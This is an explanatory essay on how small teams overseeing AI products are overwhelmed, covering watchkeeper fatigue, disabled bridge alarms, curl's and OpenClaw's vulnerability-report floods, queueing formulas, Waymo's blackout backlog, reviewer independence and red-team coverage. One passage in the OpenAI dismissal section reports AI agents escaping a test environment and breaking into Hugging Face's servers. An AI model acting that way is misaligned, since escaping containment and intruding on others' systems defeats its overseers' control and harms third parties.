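MAIB concluded that, until watchkeepers' workloads changed significantly, ships like this could no longer sail safely with only two watchkeepers. Since the 2004 study, it had investigated 12 more groundings in which a tired watchkeeper fell asleep. In nine of them, that person had been working six hours on and six hours off.

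Having too few officers was only one of the Danio's problems. Two of its seamen were qualified to stand lookout at night, as the rules required, but nobody asked them to. A notice on the bridge named lookouts for each night watch, including the unqualified cook, but it was only for show. According to MAIB, the owners almost certainly knew that lookouts weren't being posted, yet their own audit three weeks earlier had found nothing wrong. The shortage of officers made exhaustion likely, while poor use of the crew and indifferent management removed checks that might have caught the mistake.

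A better rota cannot make up for having too few people. Any pattern with equal time on and off means each person works 84 hours a week. In 2022 the freight ship Commodore Goodwill, whose crew had recently changed to eight hours on and eight off, collided with a fishing boat off Jersey, and three fishermen died. The ship was registered in the Bahamas, and Davies (2026) reports in *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse* that the Bahamas Maritime Authority found the new pattern fell short of the minimum daily rest and made a lapse of attention 5.3 times more likely. Two men were on the bridge that morning, but the lookout had only just come back from breakfast and was not working properly as part of the team.

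When calls are rare, two people sharing on-call duty for an AI product are much better off than the Danio's officers, because they can sleep between calls and the officers had to stay awake on watch. The difference shrinks as calls become more frequent. Someone who is woken several times a night and then works a normal day on the product is in roughly the same position as a chief officer who finishes his watch and then loads timber.

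### Alarms that nobody switched on

Ships can use a bridge watch alarm to guard against a lone officer falling asleep. The officer has to show signs of being awake at set intervals, such as by pressing a button. Otherwise, the alarm sounds on the bridge and then in the master's cabin. The Danio's owners had installed a new one eight months before the ship ran aground. In automatic mode it would have started as soon as the autopilot did, and MAIB thought it would probably have woken the chief officer or, failing that, the master. But the crew kept the alarm permanently off and left the key that was meant to prevent tampering in the panel.

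MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards*, a warning to the industry from November 2023, counted 81 completed investigations of collisions, groundings and similar accidents since June 2009, when international rules first made bridge watch alarms compulsory. Twenty of them, about a quarter, involved a sole watchkeeper at night or in poor visibility, a disabled alarm, or both. Officers saw the alarm as a nuisance, especially the older sort that they had to get up to reset. The key or code for switching it off was often kept on the bridge. Ships' data recorders did not log whether the alarm was on, so inspectors could not easily check afterwards. Crews at or near the minimum size also had too few people for all the work on board, and some put maintenance ahead of keeping a lookout.

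Some crew members have continued to keep watch alone with no alarm operating. In March 2025 the container ship Solong hit an anchored tanker off the English coast at 16 knots, killing a seaman, Mark Pernia. The Solong's master, Vladimir Motin, was alone on the bridge and routinely sailed with no watch alarm operating. The judge called him "a serious accident waiting to happen" and sentenced him to six years in prison, but did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision (Baker, *R v Vladimir Motin*, 2026). Three months later the skipper of the prawn trawler Crystal Stream was keeping watch alone when it struck an obstruction in a Scottish loch. Its alarm was not connected to the autopilot and was not operating, according to IIMS's *Dangers of lone watchkeeping and fatigue highlighted after loss of prawn trawler* (2026).

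An AI company with two overseers depends on software to detect harm and wake one of them. Google warns that frequent low-priority alerts tire people until they give serious ones too little attention. Adjusting the alerts can fix this, but a small team may not have time to do it, and muting them takes only a second. If the person on call mutes them and there is no backup, the other overseer is asleep and won't notice.

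## How the volume of reports overwhelms a few people

The work of reading reports grows with the number of users, unlike the work of staffing every hour of the day. If one user in a thousand complains about a faulty update, a product with 100,000 users gets 100 complaints and one with ten million gets 10,000. Somebody has to read them all, and an open-source project may have no income to hire anyone.

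Reports can also multiply when the number of users hardly changes. The free program curl, which transfers data over networks, was already in most phones, cars and televisions when AI tools made it cheap to search code for flaws. By May 2026 its maintainers were getting four to five times as many security reports as in 2024, according to Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development (*curl up 2026 summary*, 2026). His slides for a talk that October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting them at 30 minutes each came to $128,000 of engineers' time, about 400 times the cost of the scan, before anything was fixed.

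### OpenClaw's 1,309 reports

OpenClaw, the AI assistant that Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project, had 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks by late August 2026. Forks are copies of the code that other developers make so they can change it. When the project was five months old, nearly 2,000 people had sent in close to 30,000 proposed code changes, or about 200 a day, according to a published summary of Steinberger's talk *State of the Claw*. GitHub reports that some contributors ran automated systems with hundreds of proposals open at once.

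Maintainers can postpone a proposed feature more easily than a report of a security flaw. OpenClaw can run commands and hold its owner's passwords, and SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* (2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys found 21,639 copies exposed directly to the internet on 31 January 2026. Anyone who believes they have found a flaw can report it to the maintainers through a GitHub security advisory. OpenClaw received 1,309 of these advisories between 10 January and 30 April 2026, according to its own account, *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, leaving 28 with neither outcome.

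The severity labels were a poor guide to which reports mattered. The maintainers closed 95 of the 109 reports marked critical (87%) as invalid, compared with 54% of the rest. Anyone who read the critical reports first would have spent most of that time on invalid ones. Some reporters complained that the assistant runs commands, which it is meant to do, or that a person who already had the owner's access token could do harm with it. Steinberger has an obvious interest in calling such reports nonsense, and what counts as invalid depends on what his team thinks the software should guarantee. A reporter could reasonably regard a dangerous optional setting as a flaw, for example.

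OpenClaw received 1,309 reports in 111 days, or about 12 a day. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson, technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation, said each report takes two to eight hours. At that rate, OpenClaw's reports would have taken 24 to 94 hours of work a day, enough to occupy four to seventeen people working 40-hour weeks. Robinson estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, which one person could have handled in four to 24 hours.

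Robinson's figure was an assumption ("if it takes"), and it overstates the load when maintainers can close bad reports quickly. If each invalid report took half an hour and each published one took two to eight hours, the total would fall to between 13 and 42 hours a day, or work for two to seven people. But half an hour may be too little. Steinberger said in his talk that the maintainers had to inspect reports carefully, because they could not trust automated tools to settle every case, and that few reports came with a useful fix.

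The average also understates the load in the worst weeks. In the same talk, Steinberger put the rate at 16.6 reports a day. By then, 1,142 of the 1,309 had arrived. Fewer came later, as the team strengthened the software. Before OpenClaw, he stopped all other work when a security report arrived. He wrote, "Five times a year was annoying; fifteen times a day breaks the process."

Working quickly can create more work. In late January the maintainers patched a flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. Researchers soon found the patch incomplete, so the maintainers quickly released another. SecurityWeek found no known flaws left unfixed in mid-February. But the tiny team soon had help from volunteers, engineers from several companies and automated triage tools. Steinberger said that volunteers alone struggled to absorb the load.

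### Good reports take longer than bad ones

Curl's experience suggests that quick rejections may not save time for long. The project began paying rewards for reports of genuine security flaws in April 2019 and stopped on 31 January 2026. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls the decision an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". By his estimate, fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate. Many were invented by AI and described crashes that never happened in functions that didn't exist. Ending the rewards cost no money and removed one reason to send such reports.

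The junk reports had practically stopped by spring, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026). AI models were also improving over those months, so it isn't clear how much ending the bounty contributed. The workload still went up. In September 2025 a security team of seven was getting three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). By May 2026 it was getting more than one a day. During one stretch in October it got about ten a day, and Stenberg spent most of that week on them, he wrote in his newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026).

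A report that cites an invented function is easy to disprove. When the bug is real, the team has to work out whether an attacker could use it, when it entered the code and how to explain it to the public. According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days, and the better ones take longer, although the fix itself is usually quick. Seven people working full time have 280 hours a week between them, which ten reports a day would use up at four hours each. Only some of curl's maintainers are paid to work on it full time.

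The overload has already weakened one of curl's protections. Projects normally keep a reported flaw secret until they have fixed it, but since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public so that more volunteers can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws. He had considered dismissing the low-severity reports, but if curl refuses to register a real flaw in the public catalogue, the reporter can appeal and someone else will register it.

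Users have probably lost little so far, because all the flaws found in curl in recent years have been minor. As of May, the last one of high severity dated from October 2023. The maintainers have suffered more. When the volume of reports pushed Stenberg beyond his normal 50-hour week, his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about how much he worked.

Incidents take even longer. An on-call engineer at Google needs six hours on average to find the cause of one, fix it and write the review afterwards. At Google's limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift, a post staffed around the clock could handle four a day, while OpenClaw's published advisories alone came to nearly five a day. The comparison is loose, since most of those flaws were not emergencies. Google also expects a typical day to have no incidents. This spare time is useful because new reports have to wait when a responder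 is nearly always busy.

### Waiting time and spare capacity

Queueing theory, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges, describes this delay. In its simplest model, called M/M/1, a single responder handles reports in the order they arrive. Reports arrive at random, independently of one another, and the time needed to handle one varies widely around its average.

Let λ be the average number of reports per hour and s the average number of hours each takes. Utilisation, the share of the responder's time that incoming work takes up, is then ρ = λ × s. The average time a report waits before anyone starts on it is

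W = s × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

Suppose each report takes two hours and the responder is busy 80% of the time. The average wait is then 2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 8 hours. If the responder is busy 95% of the time, it is 2 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 38 hours. These are hours on duty, so for someone who works office hours, 38 hours is nearly a full week. In a 40-hour week, 80% means 16 reports and 95% means 19, so three more reports a week make the average wait almost five times as long.

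Reports arrive unevenly, so a responder needs free time to catch up after a busy morning. If only 5% of the responder's time is free, one busy morning delays reports for days, and another is likely to come before the responder has caught up.

For a team of n people who share one queue, the Erlang C formula gives the probability P that a new report finds all of them busy. Let a = λ × s, which is the average number of people the work would keep busy, so that utilisation becomes ρ = a ÷ n. Then

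P = T ÷ (S + T)

where T = aⁿ ÷ (n! × (1 − ρ)), S = 1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹ ÷ (n − 1)!, and n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The average wait is

W = P × s ÷ (n × (1 − ρ))

With one person, P equals ρ and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With eight people at 80% utilisation, a is 6.4 and P is 0.46, so the wait is 0.46 × 2 ÷ (8 × 0.2) = 0.57 hours, or about 34 minutes. The table gives the average wait for teams of different sizes when each report takes two hours.

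| Utilisation | Reports per person in a 40-hour week | One responder | Three responders | Eight responders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2 hours | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 16 | 8 hours | 2 hours 9 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 90% | 18 | 18 hours | 5 hours 27 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 38 hours | 12 hours 6 minutes | 4 hours 13 minutes |

The people in each row are equally busy, so the eight together handle eight times as many reports as the one. The larger team is faster because someone is more often free. When all eight are occupied, one of them finishes every 15 minutes on average, compared with every two hours for a person working alone. To match the eight people's 34 minutes, one person could handle only four or five reports a week and would be busy 22% of the time. A small company that wants quick answers therefore has to pay someone who is idle most of the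 time, which is hard to justify when the same person could be building the product.

Above 100% the formulas no longer apply, because the queue keeps growing. If two people had each worked eight hours every day on OpenClaw's reports, at two hours a report, they would have cleared eight a day while 12 arrived. By the end of April they would have been about 420 reports behind. Curl has been close to this limit. In *Daniel's week* for September 13, 2026, Stenberg writes that he cleared his inbox one week and had half a dozen new reports to assess before the week was over.

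Real teams differ from the model in several ways. If every report took exactly two hours, reports to a lone responder who is busy 80% of the time would wait an average of four hours instead of eight. If most took minutes and a few took days, the average wait would be more than eight hours. Erlang C also assumes that each report occupies one person, but at curl several people usually examine the same report, so seven people there can't handle seven reports at once. Handling urgent reports first shortens the wait for those reports if someone can recognise them, but OpenClaw's critical labels would have been little help with that.

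### When everyone reports at once

Both formulas assume that reports arrive independently. But users of an AI product often share one model, so a bad update can affect all of them in the same hour. A team with plenty of spare time in an ordinary week may receive a thousand complaints by evening. Reading them at one minute each would take one person nearly 17 hours.

Automated tools can cause a surge in reports even when nothing new has gone wrong. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent curl one email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs, as Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). At two hours each, the 45 would take one person 90 hours. Nearly two weeks later, the maintainers had not yet analysed the ordinary bugs. Another batch of 25 arrived in early December, just before a release, and the team postponed all of them until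 after it, according to *Daniel's week* for December 5, 2026. Postponing them was reasonable because curl had asked for the scans and Anthropic's service had rated all 25 as low severity, but a team overseeing an AI system can't put off complaints from users in danger in the same way.

A much larger operation ran into the same problem in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of the city. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in their requests created a backlog, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

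Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that traffic signals began failing at about noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for help rose well above their usual volume, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections until an agent replied. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m. it logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, both reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, but only 829 Waymo cars were in the area that day, so some must have stopped more than once. Waymo adds that some of the stops had routine causes, such as traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

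Waymo later disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026) that, as of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 agents doing this work worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The number on duty the night of the power cut isn't public. If it was also 70, and all of them had worked only on San Francisco, each would have had about 12 cars from the affected area. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute answer, each agent would have had 100 minutes of work, which is manageable over an afternoon and evening but not when most of the requests arrive at about the same time.

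Nobody outside the industry can calculate how busy such agents normally are. Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to tell him, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, a staffing ratio is little help in estimating how long a car will wait.

The surge also backed up Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) report 31 calls from the city's 911 dispatchers between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, mostly unrelated to driverless cars. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. In June 2025,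 dispatchers had also called the line five times without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor.

Once the cars had stopped, the requests were not independent. Some robotaxis blocked others, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. In a jam like that, each request takes longer to resolve as the queue grows, and none of the formulas above account for this.

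Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The evidence mostly supports him. Waymo had far more people than any very small team and hours of warning between the first dark traffic signals and the backlog. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives said that they could add agents as demand rose, but they would not tell the city's supervisors how many people they had added since the episode. One supervisor, Myrna Melgar, judged the support operation adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

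Waymo's most useful changes reduced the number of requests. Staff now get an alert when questions about dark signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a whole district as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. A very small team can reduce the number of reports more easily than it can hire. One person can't answer a thousand complaints in an evening but may be able to withdraw the update that caused them, if they notice the pattern and have the authority. With a chatbot, withdrawing the update stops the fault for everyone still using it. Waymo's cars, however, were still in the streets after the company suspended service, and the city received the most reports about them between 6 and 8 p.m.

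## Safety review when builder and reviewer are the same people

A safety review before release can keep faults from reaching users and spare a small team the resulting complaints. The review depends on a reviewer who is willing to find faults in the product, and in a company of seven, that person has usually helped build it.

### From evidence to signature

In a release review, someone gathers evidence of how the new version behaves, judges whether it is safe enough, decides whether to release it, and records the decision and the reasons for it. Suppose a developer at a small companion-app company gives the chatbot long-term memory and then reviews the feature herself.

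A builder who reviews her own chatbot memory feature will mostly test what she designed it to do, such as remembering a birthday or a sister's name. She may never test whether the chatbot brings up a user's old suicidal thoughts at a bad moment, because if that had occurred to her, she would have designed for it. A builder's tests tend to have the same gaps as the design. A colleague who didn't build the feature might think of the missing test, but if the colleague's bonus depends on the launch, she has a reason to stop looking early.

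Test results alone seldom show whether a feature is safe. If a chatbot mentions a user's dead father in one conversation out of fifty, someone has to decide whether that is touching or cruel, and a developer reviewing her own work already knows which she intended. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019), a newsletter on hospital safety, notes that confirmation bias makes it hard for people to catch their own errors. Review is also harder for someone who reports to the founder, because she has to defend every objection but can approve the feature without giving a reason.

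Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's boosters, had to judge the safety of their own company's work the night before Challenger's last launch in January 1986. They feared that cold would damage the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and advised against launching below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. But they had no statistical analysis to support the warning, and one of their O-ring experts recalled being told to quantify his concerns, as Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made* recounts. The burden of proof fell on the people with doubts, when a cautious review would have placed it on those who wanted to launch.

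The same launch illustrates the third step, the authority to stop. One Thiokol engineer refused to sign the launch document. His boss signed it instead, and the shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. A refusal stops a release only if nobody else can approve it. At xAI, managers also received repeated warnings about Grok's image tools and did not act on them. When the developer reviews her own feature, there is no separate reviewer to refuse. If she reviews the founder's feature, she can refuse, but the founder can overrule her and sets her salary.

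The written record of the review also suffers, though less obviously. Its readers will be people who weren't there, perhaps a new colleague handling an incident six months later. A developer who writes it for herself will leave out whatever seems obvious to her, including the cases she didn't test, and an employee who writes it for her boss may tone down her doubts. The new colleague then can't tell whether the team missed the fault or saw it and accepted the risk.

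### The mathematics of a second reviewer

The natural remedy is to add a reviewer. The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for doing so in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), which argues against administrators who regarded any overlap between offices as waste. The article opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau wrote that if an organisation had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", nobody could detect its errors. A lone reviewer is in this situation, since she finds out from users about anything she misses.

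Landau relied on a result by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. In Landau's words, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". For example, if reviewers work independently and each misses 10% of faults, two reviewers will both miss a given fault 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), and three will all miss it 0.1% of the time.

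Multiplying two reviewers' miss rates to get the chance that both miss a problem is valid only if a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) shows that engineers have often wrongly made this kind of assumption, using the example of the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight in 1996. Less than 40 seconds after launch, the guidance computer produced a number too large for it to handle, shut down and passed control to its backup. The backup was identical and failed for the same reason, and the rocket veered off course and disintegrated.

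Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for it. Let q be the share of faults that each reviewer misses, and let β be the share of those misses with a cause that affects both reviewers. Together they miss

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers the shared misses, which a second reviewer cannot catch. The second covers faults that both reviewers miss for separate reasons. If q is 10% and β is 30%, the total is 0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349, or about 3.5%. That is much lower than 10%, but three and a half times the 1% expected if the reviewers' misses were independent.

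A third reviewer with the same blind spots would only reduce the figure to 3.03%, because adding such reviewers never removes the shared 3%. A second reviewer who has less in common with the first would reduce it further. If only 10% of their misses have a shared cause, the pair miss 0.01 + 0.09² = 1.8%. The 30% is illustrative, and the true figure for a tiny team could be higher.

On a tiny team, the reviewer is likely to miss the same problems as the builder. Members of such a team have often worked together before, use the same tools and learn about a feature from the same conversations. By the time one of them reviews it, she has heard the builder explain why it is safe. They probably have the same idea of a typical user, and they all need the launch to go well because their wages depend on it. *On Diversity, and the Elusiveness of Independence*, a conference paper on dependable systems,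 makes the general point that people ask someone else to check their work because the other person is different and may see problems they have missed.

Working separately doesn't guarantee that people's errors will be independent. In one experiment, programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and researchers ran a million tests on them. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two colleagues in one room have far more in common than those programmers did, so they may be even more likely to miss the same problems.

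### What happens when nurses check each other

Hospitals have used second checks for decades. Many require two nurses to verify a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it, and researchers have measured how many errors these checks miss.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses completed one for 93.5% of these. But only 36 checks, 1% of those required, were independent. In the rest, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second, which the researchers call priming.

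Double checks made no clear difference to errors where the hospital required them. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the uncertainty range extended from 35% lower to 21% higher. The comparison group was only 231 doses with an incomplete check or none, and 36 independent checks were too few to show whether independence would have helped. Where checking was optional, nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may have paid more attention when they chose to check, though those who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

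Earlier research is no more conclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of these measured only how often nurses double-checked. Another, in a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. The third was a simulation in which researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Pairs of nurses caught the wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% for nurses checking alone, and the wrong drug 100% of the time, compared with 54%. However, the two groups handled different medicines, and the pairs had insulin, which nurses may check more carefully.

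The review also covers a much larger trial from 1992, which included 129,234 doses on the wards of a geriatric unit. Double-checking reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per thousand doses, a fall of 29%. Multiplying the two checkers' miss rates would predict a 90% fall if the second checker worked independently and missed 10% of errors. Part of the gap may come from the error count, which relied partly on voluntary reports.

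Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that the review mainly showed how few good studies existed, and that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. The two positions are compatible because most of the evidence concerns checks that weren't independent, or whose independence nobody recorded, so we can learn little from it about the kind ISMP recommends.

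Hospital studies show that staff rarely carry out double checks in full. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or shortened checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, a belief that the risk was low, or the lack of a second nurse. In a simulation reported in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. Junior staff may also hesitate to correct a senior colleague, as researchers observed in the simulation with planted errors. All of these problems are likely in a company where the only available reviewer is busy with her own feature and the builder is her boss.

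Checking a medicine is also easier in one respect than reviewing an AI feature, because the second nurse can compare the dose with a written order. An AI reviewer often has no right answer to compare with, so the builder's opinion may influence her more. She can reduce this influence without extra staff by trying the feature before she hears the builder's explanation or sees the test results.

### When a second checker makes things worse

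The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra checkers can make a system less safe. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that adding them could reduce security. His argument, quoted at length in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, has three parts.

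One problem with redundancy is that an extra component can cause a failure that disables the others. An extra engine may keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it may also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan concluded that past a certain number, more engines make the aircraft less safe. A second reviewer is unlikely to do so much damage, but if she can publish releases on her own, attackers have a second account to steal. If both people must approve every release, an attacker needs both accounts.

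Sagan's next concern was shirking. Unlike engines, people know when they have backups, and they may take less care if they expect a colleague to catch what they miss. In his illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards at 60% each would together stop 84% of attacks, but six would stop none. In a reply in the same journal, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) objected that no public data supported these numbers. If each new guard instead reduced the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, total protection would rise to nearly 100% and stay there as many more guards were added.

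When a company adds a second reviewer, the danger comes from the combination of shirking and shared causes of error. The table shows the share of faults that both reviewers miss, calculated with the beta-factor formula. One careful reviewer working alone misses 10% of faults.

| Share of faults each of the two misses | No shared causes | 30% of misses shared | 60% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
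| 10% (no shirking) | 1.0% | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| 15% | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 6.3% | 10.6% | 16.0% |

Adding a second reviewer who shares 30% of the first one's misses still helps unless both become so careless that each misses more than about 24% of faults. Sagan's 15 percentage points would raise each reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 25%, and the pair would then do slightly worse than one careful person. Under Bunn's milder assumption, the pair would miss 5.4% of faults. Adding a second reviewer therefore usually helps, but two close colleagues who rely on each other can lose the whole benefit.

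Sagan's final concern was greater risk-taking, and he offered Challenger as an example. Each booster joint had a second O-ring to seal it if the first failed. Four senior Thiokol managers had favoured a delay, but they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup ring. The cold had made both rings less resilient. Others explain the decision by pressure to launch, or by NASA's gradual acceptance of risk, which makes the case weaker evidence for Sagan's concern.

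A software team could make the same mistake by releasing features faster because a second reviewer now checks them. If one reviewer misses 10% of faults and two miss 3.5%, releasing 2.9 times as many features would let through as many faults as before, assuming each feature still has the same number of faults.

Other specialists disputed how widely Sagan's argument applies. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) thought that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to guarding nuclear sites. A computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. It modeled a simple, generic security system, so it could not show how strong the effects are among real guards, let alone among software reviewers.

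Bunn also pointed out an advantage of larger groups. The forces that handle nuclear weapons never let one person act alone, and EU banking law requires at least two people to direct a bank, but a small group may not have enough people to follow such a rule. If a team of two requires both signatures, holidays and illness could block releases for up to 14 weeks a year unless the team suspends the rule or borrows a reviewer. It would be sensible to require two signatures to release an update but only one to withdraw it, since a harmful update may have to come down while one of them is asleep.

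Peter Steinberger used to publish releases of the OpenClaw assistant by himself. According to the project, another employee of its foundation recently began sharing the job, and each release now follows a script, must pass set checks and needs a sign-off. The project also tests the whole assistant automatically on every proposed change, instead of waiting for someone to try it on a laptop. Steinberger does not explain whether the person who signs off must be different from the person who prepared the release. If not, the two may just be taking turns, which would cover absences but would not ensure that a second person reviews each release.

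### Independence in a large company

A large company can afford reviewers who do nothing else, but it still employs them and can dismiss them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals by 2 October, including reports that some of the allegedly shared information might have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the cases both sides made in public a week later.

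OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said that its work required a high degree of trust. It said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of the way he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident made public in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He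 believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared. OpenAI's general argument is reasonable, because safety staff need confidential material and a company that couldn't punish leaks would probably give them less of it. But even if OpenAI is right about the facts, colleagues may now be slower to disagree openly, as the researchers fear, because most of those colleagues haven't seen the evidence either. The three researchers may not have been the people who approve releases, but their case still shows that a large staff doesn't protect reviewers from the company whose products they examine.

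They addressed their letter of complaint to several safety oversight groups, which OpenAI was large enough to have. An employee of a seven-person company who disagrees with the founder about a release may have nobody else there to write to.

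## How many testers red-teaming needs

A safety reviewer can only judge failures that somebody has found, and the purpose of red-teaming is to find them. How many testers a product needs depends on how quickly additional testers stop finding new failures. Suppose three people test a companion app. One gets it to praise fasting, another gets it to invent a drug dose, and all three notice that it flirts with a user who says she is 14. A fourth tester would find some of the same failures and perhaps one new one.

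### A formula from office software

In the early 1990s, software designers wanted to know how many people had to try an interface before its confusing menus and misleading buttons came to light. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted a simple formula to data from 11 studies, some with ordinary users as testers and some with people who inspected the interface for faults:

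share found = 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ

L is the chance that one tester finds a given fault, and n is the number of testers. One tester misses the fault with probability 1 − L, so if the testers work independently, all n miss it with probability (1 − L)ⁿ.

L, the share of faults one tester finds, averaged 0.31 across the studies. At that rate, five testers find 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% of the faults. But L ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, and at 0.12 the same five testers find only 47%. The table shows how quickly a small team's coverage falls as faults get harder to find.

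| Chance that one tester finds a given fault (L) | Found by 3 testers | Found by 5 | Found by 30 | Found by 100 | Testers needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 67% | 84% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 7 |
| 0.10 | 27% | 41% | 96% | Over 99% | 22 |
| 0.02 | 6% | 10% | 45% | 87% | 114 |
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 3% | 10% | 2,302 |

A fault with a low L, the chance that any one tester encounters it, can still do great harm. MeasuringU, a usability research firm, cites the butterfly ballot and treats its confusing layout as a fault with an L of 0.10. It takes 22 testers to have a 90% chance of seeing that fault at least once.

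Even very rare failures matter in a widely used AI product. If each of Chai's 2 million daily users had one conversation a day, a failure that occurred once in a million conversations would happen about twice a day. A tester who held 1,000 ordinary conversations would have a 0.1% chance of seeing it, and three such testers would together have a 0.3% chance. Red-teamers improve these odds by targeting likely weaknesses, but this only helps with weaknesses they already suspect.

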